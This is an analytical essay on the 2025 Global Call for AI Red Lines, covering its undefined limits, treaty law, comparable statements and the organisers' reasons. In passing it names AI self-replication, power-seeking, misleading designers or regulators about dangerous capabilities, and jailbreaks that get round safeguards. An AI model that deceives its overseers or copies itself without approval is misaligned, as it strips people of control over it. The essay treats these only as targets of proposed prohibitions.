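# Calls for an AI agreement that leave its content undefined

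## What the calls ask for and what they leave open

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), published on 22 September 2025. Its signatories, who include Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers, urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. They say the lines must be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line here is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour considered too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The statement does not list these uses or behaviours and leaves governments to negotiate the list.

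The Global Call is therefore a procedural demand, which is a request that governments or companies reach an agreement or set limits, without specifying the content of either. A substantive demand asks for a specific rule, such as a ban on a named act or a cap at a named level. For example, a demand to agree on a speed limit by next year is procedural, while a demand that no car go faster than 50 kilometres an hour in a town is substantive.

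People who share worries about AI disagree about the value of procedural demands. Some think only a text with open terms can get rivals to negotiate. Others think such a text postpones the choices that matter. Still others would first settle how the talks should run, or agree on a few limits. These positions all rest on claims about what the calls contain, so this section starts with their wording.

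### The organisers and the signatories

Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CeSIA started the project and the other two joined as partners, according to *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, the organisers' launch post on the forum LessWrong. The press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists twenty more partner organisations.

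Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call in New York at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The organisers scheduled a presentation at UN headquarters for 25 September.

More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed at launch. By July 2026 the campaign's website showed more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. Sources differ slightly on the early figures. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) also gives over 200 people, but *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by campaign supporters on the OECD's AI policy website, gives only "50+" organisations. The numbers measure prominence more than public support, because the organisers invite only people and bodies "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and they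 review each submission.

The signatories are unusually varied. The organisations listed include PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds such systems. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals, but the companies' chief executives did not, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out at the time.

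### The text of the call

The statement is only a few paragraphs long. Most of it describes dangers: engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children and adults, threats to national security, mass unemployment, human rights violations, and a gradual loss of human control over AI systems. It then describes the agreement the signatories have in mind. The red lines should be "clear and verifiable", build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold every provider of advanced AI to "shared thresholds".

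Any good red line would have these properties, but none of them is itself a red line. Transformer noted this too in its report on the launch, and contrasted the call with an earlier statement by scientists that did name limits.

In the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the campaign's website, the organisers give ten examples of red lines, six on uses of AI and four on the behaviour of AI systems, ranging from nuclear launch decisions to self-replication. They also state that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that definitions must come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". According to a further note, the answers may not reflect the views of every signatory, so signatories have endorsed only the short text of the call.

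Readers of the news coverage could easily miss this. AFP listed several of the examples in the middle of its report on the letter, and The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* opened with two of them, impersonating humans and self-replicating, as things the signatories had agreed AI should never do.

### What a complete limit must state

How much the Global Call leaves open depends on how much there is to settle. Before an inspector could apply a limit on AI, somebody would have to write down:

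- the systems that the limit covers;
- the act or capability that it bans;
- the threshold, which is the measured level of capability or risk at which the rule begins to apply;
- the test that shows whether a system has reached the threshold;
- the person or body that decides whether a developer has complied;
- the consequence for a developer or user who crosses the line.

Self-replication shows why each of these needs its own wording. Even a rule that sounds nearly complete, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, still has to specify which systems and acts it covers. One commenter on the launch post objected that such a ban might cover harmless software already in use, because evolutionary algorithms (programs that search for a solution by copying and varying candidate answers) contain self-replicating parts. Another reader replied that copying inside a contained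 program differs from a program spreading across the internet. That distinction is sensible, but the rule did not yet include it.

The same discussion turned to self-improvement, which the FAQ includes in the same example. A commenter asked whether the ban would apply only to fully autonomous improvement, and whether having a human rubber-stamp the system's decisions would be enough to comply. AI companies already use their models to write code, help design hardware and evaluate other models, so the answer determines whether the ban would affect ordinary work at every large AI company or hardly any of it.

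A red line can apply to a use of AI or to a system's behaviour, and "no mass surveillance by AI" could mean either. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* explains that under a ban on the use, the system may remain technically able to conduct surveillance, and the duty to refrain falls on whoever deploys it. Under a ban on the behaviour, the developer must build the system so that it never conducts surveillance, even when a user orders it to.

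Thresholds are also hard to set because many of the harms in question come in degrees. The OECD.AI post suggests marking one boundary below which behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area in between. For some subjects the grey area is large. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave the example of a ban on "advising on weapons of mass destruction" and noted that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph of chemistry that means nothing to a layman may save a specialist weeks of work. The Forum also noted a different difficulty with defamation and discrimination, whose legal definitions vary by country.

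The choice of test can matter more than the wording of the ban. The OECD.AI post holds that developers should have to show, before release and with high confidence, that a system will not cross a behavioural red line. Average error rates would not prove this, because malicious users deliberately search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a system's safeguards. The post concedes that the developers of today's large language models probably cannot supply such proof. So the same ban, "no AI system may help a user build a biological weapon", would probably keep every current language model off the market under this test but would allow most of them under another, such as a fixed set of sample questions.

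The campaign's materials differ on who should define the lines. The FAQ assigns the definitions to dialogues between scientists and diplomats. The OECD.AI post has policymakers, regulators and experts draw the boundaries, and puts the burden of proof on developers. According to The Verge, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, told reporters at the launch that an independent global institution would eventually have to define, monitor and enforce the lines. These arrangements could coexist, with diplomats writing a general ban and an institution filling in the details, but nobody has written down how the work would be divided.

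The calls also leave open what should happen when a line is crossed. The FAQ points to a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy, under which the company must "halt further development" of models above a critical level of skill in cyberattacks until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule sets a consequence but leaves the company to judge its own compliance, and the organisers write that the definitions would need to be strengthened and harmonised between companies. *AI red lines*, a later research agenda on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, still lists the response to a crossed line among the matters to work out, and mentions options ranging from taxes to "severe protective actions".

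A complete limit, with invented figures, might read: "No company may release a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if, in a standard test on an isolated network, the model sets up a working copy of itself on a second server in more than 1% of attempts. A national testing institute runs the test. A company that releases a model that fails may not sell it in any country that is party to the agreement." Governments could disagree over almost every term and number in this example, and the Global Call supplies none of them.

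### Precision, obligation and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) describes international rules along three scales, and a rule can be strict on one and open on another. Precision is how exactly the wording defines the conduct in question. Obligation is how strongly the rule binds, from an expression of hope to a legal duty. Delegation is how far the parties let a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, interpret or enforce the rule.

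An agreement can rank high on one scale and low on another. An arms control treaty between two rivals may bind both strongly and set exact limits on warheads, yet have no court to rule on disputes. The World Trade Organization's rule of "national treatment", under which a state must treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones, binds strongly and has a dispute system, but its wording is general. It works because panels of adjudicators have decided case by case what that wording means. When an agreement is imprecise but delegates its interpretation, adjudicators work out the details that negotiators left open. If there is no adjudicator, each party interprets its own duties.

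On these scales, the Global Call ranks high on obligation. Its signatories want an agreement that enforces existing commitments and makes companies accountable, and the press release warns of what will happen "without binding international rules". It also ranks fairly high on delegation, since robust enforcement is hard to imagine without an enforcing body, though the text names none. The FAQ suggests one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and proposes that any future treaty rest on a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both.

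The Global Call has no precision to rate, which is different from having low precision. The trade rule is vague, but a panel can interpret its words, whereas an adjudicator who received the Global Call would have no rule to apply. Nobody drafted the call as a rule, though, and its words "clear and verifiable" demand high precision in the eventual agreement. The signatories ask governments for exact limits, enforcement and a date, but they take a position only on the enforcement and the date.

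### Forum, participants and voting rule

The Global Call leaves open both the limits and how governments should decide on them. It is addressed to "governments" but does not specify which ones have to take part, where they should meet or how they should vote.

These omissions matter because the answers largely determine the result. Where a forum works by consensus, a single state can block a text. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, but on most matters its resolutions are only recommendations. A group of willing states can move faster than either and adopt stricter rules, but those rules bind only the group. This limit matters a great deal for AI because most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are in the United States and China. Transformer judged in September 2025 that the call was unlikely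 to change much in practice, mainly because of American opposition to international AI rules.

The FAQ sketches several routes, which the organisers present as complementary:

- A "coalition of the willing", perhaps drawn from countries in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, could carry the idea into the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group.
- The UN's new Independent Scientific Panel on AI could publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable.
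- States could endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance could consult scientists, companies and civil society, and summarise a set of red lines at its meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

The FAQ gives two alternatives for the end of 2026. Either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers from an alliance of willing states would issue a joint statement that launches negotiations on a binding treaty.

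The FAQ sets a much smaller goal than the operative sentence. In that sentence, the signatories urge governments to have an agreement by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines in it are operational and enforced. In the FAQ, talks on a binding treaty are only about to start by then. A General Assembly resolution in December 2026 could therefore meet the demand by the standard of the FAQ but not by that of the text, which is the only one of the two that the signatories signed.

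### "International agreement" or "international political agreement"

Part of this gap may come from the word "political", which appears in some versions of the call but not others. The English text on the campaign's website in July 2026 has "an international agreement". The same sentence in the French version, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, has "un accord politique international" (an international political agreement). The Verge quoted the English call at launch with the word "political", and the OECD.AI post describes it the same way.

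Both English versions of the demand, with and without the word, were in circulation in the week of the launch, perhaps because journalists worked from an earlier draft. The press release of 22 September already used the phrase "international agreement", and so did the operative sentence as CoinGeek, a trade news site, quoted it on 25 September. The Global Call for AI Red Lines page had the same wording in February 2026. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion that the organisers later raised their demand by deleting the word.

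The terms "international agreement" and "political agreement" differ considerably in law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs how states make treaties, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. "International agreement" can therefore mean a treaty. A political agreement is a joint commitment by governments that is not legally binding. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed on principles for borders, security and human rights in Europe.

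A state usually needs its parliament's consent to join a treaty. It must then perform the treaty in good faith, may leave only on the terms that the treaty or general law allows, and is legally responsible for any breach. Ministers can conclude a political agreement quickly at a summit, and a later government can drop it without breaking the law, though this does some harm to its reputation. A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty or a political agreement. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one.

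AI policy already has examples of both treaties and political understandings. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The American and Chinese presidents reached a political understanding in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

A political agreement can be precise, and it can have consequences if governments write its terms into their own laws. But "robust enforcement mechanisms" are hard to reconcile with a text that creates no legal duty. With the word "political", the Global Call asks for an agreement that governments could plausibly finish in fifteen months but that would have little force in law. Without it, the Global Call may be asking for a treaty. The press release, which mentions binding rules, supports the second reading. The FAQ suggests a way to combine the two, with a political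 statement first and a binding treaty later, at no stated date.

### Three other statements

Other public statements on AI leave different things open, and the contrast shows that an empty list of limits is a choice.

Eighteen months before the Global Call, in March 2024, scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, and the participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), names five limits and describes the list as not exhaustive:

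- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless humans have expressly approved the step and help to carry it out. The limit covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
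- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other four lines.

These demands are substantive but incomplete by the list of six parts above. They apply to every AI system ("no AI system"), so they again cover the evolutionary algorithms. Their thresholds are adverbs and adjectives: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". The OECD.AI post describes the limit on power-seeking as especially hard and raises the question of whether it would cover a persuasive answer to a prompt, or a system that gathers computing power for a harmless goal set by its user. It describes self-replication as easier, since copying is an identifiable action.

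The limits also differ in wording. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception ban a capability (no system "should be able to"), while the one on power-seeking bans an action. A model that could copy itself breaches the first kind of rule even if it never has, and a laboratory can test for that capability before release. A ban on an action can't be enforced against a capable model until it acts, or until somebody finds a way to predict that it will.

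The Beijing scientists went further than the Global Call on tests, decision-makers and consequences. They proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and that developers have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met the common standard. The scientists did not give figures for the registration levels or set a date for an international agreement, and they wrote that methods to "operationalize these red lines" still had to be developed.

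Transformer noted that many of the same people, including senior Chinese scientists, signed both texts. So the Global Call's organisers had possible limits to choose from, but they left them out to keep the coalition broad and give negotiators room.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025, takes the opposite approach. It calls for a single ban, on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at practically every mental task. The ban should stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement is clear about what it would ban, but it gives no measure of how close to superintelligence a company may come.

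The conditions for lifting the ban are even vaguer. It is unclear what share of which scientists would make a broad consensus, whether public support would mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or an opinion poll, and in which countries it would be needed. Nobody is named to judge whether the conditions have been met, so a supporter who expects them to be met in five years can sign the same sentence as one who expects them never to be met. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes a ban with nearly identical conditions but adds an international AI safety authority, again modelled on the atomic energy agency, to approve training runs. The entry shows how supporters of a short ban begin to specify institutions once they want a government to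 act on it.

"Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, is closer to the Global Call. It asks for an international effort to build tools, which is narrower than asking for an agreement, since engineers and governments could build the tools without first settling what to enforce with them. But it does not specify what pace would be too fast.

| Text | What it names | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
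| IDAIS Beijing statement, March 2024 | Five limits; registration, audits and market access as means of enforcement | Thresholds and tests; any date for an agreement |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | A deadline; enforcement | Every limit; forum, participants and voting rule |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence; two conditions for lifting it | Where superintelligence begins; who judges the conditions, and how |
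| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international effort on tools | The pace |

### What a deadline of fifteen months could cover

The end-of-2026 deadline falls a little over fifteen months after 22 September 2025. Whether that is enough time depends on which stage of treaty-making the deadline refers to.

The process often begins with a non-binding declaration in which states say that a problem exists and that they ought to act on it. States then adopt a negotiating mandate, the decision that opens treaty talks and sets their subject, forum, rules and target date. Much of the argument over content can take place at this stage, because a state that keeps a topic out of the mandate may never have to discuss it again. Delegates then negotiate, usually over several sessions, turning proposals into articles and putting square brackets around the words they disagree on.

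Drafting ends with adoption, which fixes the treaty's wording but does not bind any state to it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, adoption needs the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text, or a two-thirds majority at an international conference, unless the conference chooses another rule by the same majority. States then sign, which in most modern treaties signals an intention to join and carries a duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, generally after approval at home. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications that its text requires.

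The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, went through all of these stages. The General Assembly mandated a treaty conference in December 2017, after more than a decade of preparatory talks. Delegates began formal negotiations in September 2018 and adopted the text in June 2023. The sixtieth ratification came on 19 September 2025, three days before the launch of the Global Call, and the treaty entered into force in January 2026. The process took about eight years from mandate to binding law, including more than two and a half years after the text was adopted.

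The organisers cite this treaty, with the year 2025, among the precedents in their FAQ. The years in that list refer to different stages, so readers can't use them to work out how long such agreements take. The list dates the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970), the Biological Weapons Convention (1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) by their entry into force; the three had opened for signature in 1968, 1972 and 1993. It dates the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) and the Mine Ban Treaty (1997) by when states first signed them. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) is a non-binding resolution and had no stages after adoption.

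Fifteen months is enough for a declaration and can be enough for a negotiating mandate, and the FAQ's two alternatives for December 2026 go roughly that far. Fifteen months could also be enough for a political agreement with a few actual limits, if the main governments already wanted the same ones, because such an agreement skips ratification and entry into force. Finishing a treaty text in that time would require a mandate within the first months and very few disputed passages. A framework agreement, which sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols, would be quicker to draft than a full list of bans but would still need ratification. The OECD.AI post mentions a framework convention as one possible form.

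Of these outcomes, only a treaty in force, with working tests and inspectors to run them, fully matches the words "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It would also exceed fifteen months by the most, and the negotiators would have had to spend the first part of those months working out what to prohibit.

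## The case for leaving the limits to negotiators

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA, started the Global Call and led it with Niki Iliadis. Most of the case for leaving the limits open comes from comments he posted on LessWrong in autumn 2025 in reply to critics of the call's wording.

In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell require a red line to be precise enough to test. He argues that a broad coalition should first demand that limits exist, and that scientists and diplomats should then write them. He told reporters at the launch that if nations cannot yet agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do". HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reprinted the remark.

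In a separate comment, Segerie explained why CeSIA concentrates on red lines. Many more people agree on the risks of AI than on the solutions, he wrote, so raising awareness of the risks might be more productive and urgent than arguing for a particular policy. He still saw benefits in pushing for a policy and thought red lines might be a good one for a coalition to promote. Even rival states want to avoid the worst outcomes, many research institutes and advocacy groups already endorsed the idea, and most AI companies had accepted it in principle at a 2024 summit in Seoul. He added that the red lines proposed so far were largely vague and could not yet be implemented.

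### The risk of losing signatories

Segerie wrote that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Public figures have to answer for every sentence they endorse, so each added limit gives them another reason to decline. If 95% of the people invited would accept any given limit, and their objections to different limits were unrelated, only about 60% would accept a text with ten limits. The signatories ranged from PauseAI to a company that builds the systems PauseAI wants to halt, so even one strict limit could have driven away those at one end of the coalition.

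Gathering signatories was slow even without limits to argue over. Some of Segerie's team expected to finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Segerie expected it to take longer, but says he still underestimated the time by an order of magnitude.

However, he doesn't describe in these comments any invitees who turned down a draft with a named limit, or any signatory who insisted that the list stay empty. His claim is a forecast, as the word "likely" shows, and he published it after the launch to defend a decision already made. It deserves some weight because he had spent months dealing with the people concerned, but outsiders can't check it.

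The campaign's own materials also make the forecast harder to believe. The FAQ from Global Call for AI Red Lines describes its examples as boundaries that "can command broad international consensus". It presents the ban on AI control of nuclear launches as a principle that the United States and China already accept, and the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance as one that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted. Unless the FAQ overstates this consensus, a call that named only the nuclear limit should have lost very few people. The organisers could reply that such a call would have driven away child-protection groups and people worried about loss of control, because it left out their concerns. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a longer list would have failed.

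Other texts suggest that prominent people will sign specific limits. The scientists at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing endorsed five. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed both the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands a specific ban. At the UN Security Council's session on AI, in the same week as the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and wanted a binding instrument by the following year. According to Segerie's own summary, France and China also spoke against such weapons. These speakers were repeating established positions, which is easier than signing somebody else's draft, but they did not treat a specific limit as diplomatically impossible.

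The organisers would probably have lost signatories by listing ten limits. The evidence that any single limit would have ended the project is much weaker.

### Leaving out the word "extinction"

The Global Call warns that people may find it increasingly hard to "exert meaningful human control" over AI. It does not mention human extinction, which disappointed some readers on LessWrong. Segerie replied that the organisers had deliberately left the word out, after long hesitation, because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wanted to build the broadest and most influential coalition they could.

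He also argued that the substitute phrase loses little. Most scenarios in which AI kills everyone begin with people losing control of it, so a rule that prevents the loss of control also blocks those scenarios. A former minister who considers extinction far-fetched can support that rule alongside a researcher who considers it likely. The phrase also covers outcomes that "extinction" would miss, since, as several commenters pointed out, humanity could survive and still permanently lose its say over the future.

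The organisers do report some testing for this decision. Segerie mentions outside advice and "early experiments with signatories", which suggested that policymakers and the public find loss of control the more concrete idea. He does not say how many people took part or what wording they saw. One reader asked whether "prevented" meant that the word was generally off-putting or something more specific, and Segerie's earlier explanation did not answer this.

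In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". The word "extinction" did not deter the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed that statement but not the Global Call. But most of the signatories were scientists and executives, so the statement is little evidence of how the word would affect former presidents and human rights organisations, the groups Segerie was worried about.

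Some signatories expressed a similar idea in their own words. On the campaign's website, Russell says that highly capable AI may be the most significant event in human history and calls on world powers to ensure that it "is not the last".

Leaving out the word "extinction" is easier to defend than leaving out limits. The word describes the danger rather than the conduct to be banned, so a diplomat can write a complete rule against losing control of AI without it, but cannot write one without a limit.

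### Wordings that could do harm

Segerie's second reason for leaving out limits was doubt about which ones were right. He wrote that even people on the core team were too unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions were "net negative", or worse than no limit at all. At one point he was almost certain that putting concrete red lines in the text was a bad idea.

The organisers' research agenda, *AI red lines*, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose full version OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. The agenda calls that caution reasonable given what people knew then, but says that a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, its successor, would probably have been a mistake. Such a ban would have stopped a largely harmless technology and made people slower to believe the next warning.

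AI researchers outside the campaign have raised the same difficulty. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found participants divided on whether red lines are an effective way to govern AI that does AI research. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. For example, a rule that AI may write at most half of a company's code would be fairly easy to check, but a company could break it by automating routine work, or obey it while AI made all the important discoveries. Another participant, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule applies the same way in all circumstances, so nobody can argue for an exception, even a justified one.

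This is Segerie's best-supported argument, because he is reporting his own team's uncertainty rather than predicting how others would have reacted. It still does not show that the call had to omit specific limits. Limits in a public call are not binding, so a bad one would do much less damage there than in an agreement. The organisers could have offered two or three limits as provisional, as the IDAIS scientists did when they described their list as not exhaustive.

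The uncertainty is also a reason to doubt the deadline. If a small team that wanted red lines could not settle the wording in the months before the launch, governments with opposing interests will struggle to do it in fifteen months.

### Negotiators as authors

Segerie thinks the exact wording of a red line is "pretty finicky" and has to come from a dedicated negotiation. One reason is expertise. The FAQ now suggests that specialists in each threatened field should develop proposals, and points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on them. In a March 2026 report, the organisation began listing ways people could misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons. Its inspectors know far more about this than the organisers of a general AI campaign.

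The other reason to leave the limits to negotiators is that officials who help write a rule understand what they conceded and why, and can defend the result at home. A finished list from campaigners may look like an attempt to do the officials' job. One supporter, who knew of the project before its launch, wrote on LessWrong that leaving the limits open shows the eventual negotiators that the organisers value negotiators' autonomy.

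Segerie would leave some details out of the treaty as well. He suggests that a technical body could turn each prohibition into tests and thresholds and revise them as the science changes. He accepts that the thresholds may be arbitrary, since what matters to him is that they exist. He argues that regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft pick a tolerable chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and could just as well have picked one ten times higher or lower.

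People who favour detailed treaties agree with part of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary, but it describes many of its numbers as guesses and says that such details might not belong in the treaty at all. It gives the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves the specifics of nuclear inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

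But this comparison only supports leaving out the numbers. The draft treaty states what it is meant to prevent, and nuclear inspectors know which weapon their inspections are meant to stop. A technical body can choose the threshold for a ban on self-replication, but it cannot decide with any authority whether self-replication or mass surveillance should be banned. The aviation example also supports leaving out only the numbers, because regulators had agreed that they wanted to prevent crashes before they argued about the probability of one.

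An arbitrary threshold can still be controversial. Raising or lowering it tenfold could decide whether a company may sell its main product, and the company's government would know that when negotiating.

The ownership argument also has a weakness. No state signed the Global Call, so negotiators could have changed or ignored any limits it proposed. The organisers had more reason to fear that naming a limit would keep a government away from the talks than that it would constrain the government once there.

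### The direction the text gives

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the Global Call amounted to a request for good regulation. Segerie answered that it was "far from generic" and listed what it asks for:

- The agreement must be international, so a law in California would not meet the demand.
- It must consist of prohibitions. A company could not comply just by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and then releasing the model whatever they showed.
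- It should address the dangers that the text describes, including loss of human control.
- It should build on existing rules and hold companies to shared thresholds, which could mean merging the limits in their separate safety policies.
- It must come with enforcement, perhaps through the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and by the end of 2026.

These points do exclude some proposals, such as a voluntary summit declaration, a treaty concluded in 2030, or a promise by companies to publish their safety tests. They also call for prohibition, whereas much of AI policy asks developers to assess and reduce risks while they continue their work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of intolerable risk to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which all rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management.

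Within those bounds, though, governments could agree to almost anything. A treaty that only kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would satisfy the text, though it would hardly affect AI companies. A ban on AI improving itself would also satisfy it, and could stop much of the companies' research.

The instruction to build on existing rules does little to narrow the choice of limits, because those rules differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governance in those jurisdictions fits poorly with the international debate on red lines, which is mostly about what models can do. A negotiator who started from these national rules would write a different first draft from one who started from the companies' safety policies.

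Segerie's list is therefore an answer to the charge that the call is empty. It specifies what kind of instrument governments should write, where, and by when, but leaves them to decide whom it would restrain.

### Media coverage and policy influence

Segerie also counts the publicity as a success in itself. He wrote that the call received about 300 media mentions, including in the Associated Press, AFP, the BBC, *The New York Times* and *Le Monde*. He called the message that Nobel laureates want global AI regulation "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized".

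The figure is his own. Newspapers and websites reprint agency reports, so a count of mentions can include the same article many times. It also doesn't measure how many officials read the coverage or whether any of them changed their position. Some of the coverage presented the FAQ's examples as the signatories' demands. The message Segerie describes is also just the general one of global regulation, without the prohibitions and enforcement that he says set the call apart.

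The actions of officials and other campaigners would be better evidence of influence. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council about the call in the week it was launched, and Segerie wrote that diplomats had never before discussed red lines for AI so openly at such a high level. He also reported that almost all the council's members favoured AI regulation or red lines. This shows that the campaign reached diplomats, but it hardly shows that it persuaded them. Guterres, for instance, had already set a 2026 target for a treaty on autonomous weapons in his 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the council session, although Segerie did not take this as a rejection of every international norm.

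The phrase "red lines" has spread. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* reports that in February 2026, 145 professors in Germany signed a statement that echoed the Global Call and demanded binding safety rules and an international agreement with "red lines". The FAQ claims contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Repeated phrases and meetings can lead to policy, and they are closer to it than newspaper articles, but they don't amount to a government proposing a text.

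### The promised work on concrete limits

Segerie presented the call as a first step, to be followed by a search for the best red lines. In one reply he said he had run a workshop that day on prioritising concrete limits. This part of his case is the easiest to check because the organisers published a plan.

*AI red lines* lists projects for lawyers, engineers, forecasters and campaigners. Some concern diplomacy, such as choosing between a UN resolution, a G7 agreement and a coalition of willing states, finding a government to champion the idea, and preparing a fallback. Others would supply the missing content, including a survey to find out which limits to pursue first, a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of each, and treaty language that governments could adopt. The agenda also proposes a public tracker of how close AI systems are to dangerous thresholds, and forecasts of when they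 will cross them.

The agenda takes AI that speeds up AI research as a starting point for merging company thresholds, and this example shows how much work merging would take. OpenAI's critical threshold, as the agenda quotes it, includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is based on "effective training compute", which combines computing power with more efficient methods. It applies if effective training compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. OpenAI thus measures the time between model generations and sets its threshold at a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic measures growth in inputs and sets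 its threshold at double the average pace. To merge them, somebody would have to choose a measure and a baseline before choosing a number.

The agenda suggests that experts set new thresholds by first fixing an acceptable level of risk, then using models of how harm occurs to work out which capabilities would exceed it. It cites the civil aviation standard, which allows a catastrophic system failure about once in a billion flight hours.

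| Project in the agenda | What the organisers had reported by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Merge companies' thresholds | Workshops in New York (October 2025) and London (March 2026) |
| Propose thresholds through expert workshops | A workshop at UNESCO in Paris (February 2026), with consensus on political obstacles |
| Identify which limits to pursue | Candidate limits from a London session (December 2025); more detailed examples in the FAQ |
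| Survey opinion on specific limits | A French poll on red lines in general |
| Tracker, costs-and-benefits paper, forecasts | No results mentioned in the FAQ's progress summary or Segerie's CV |

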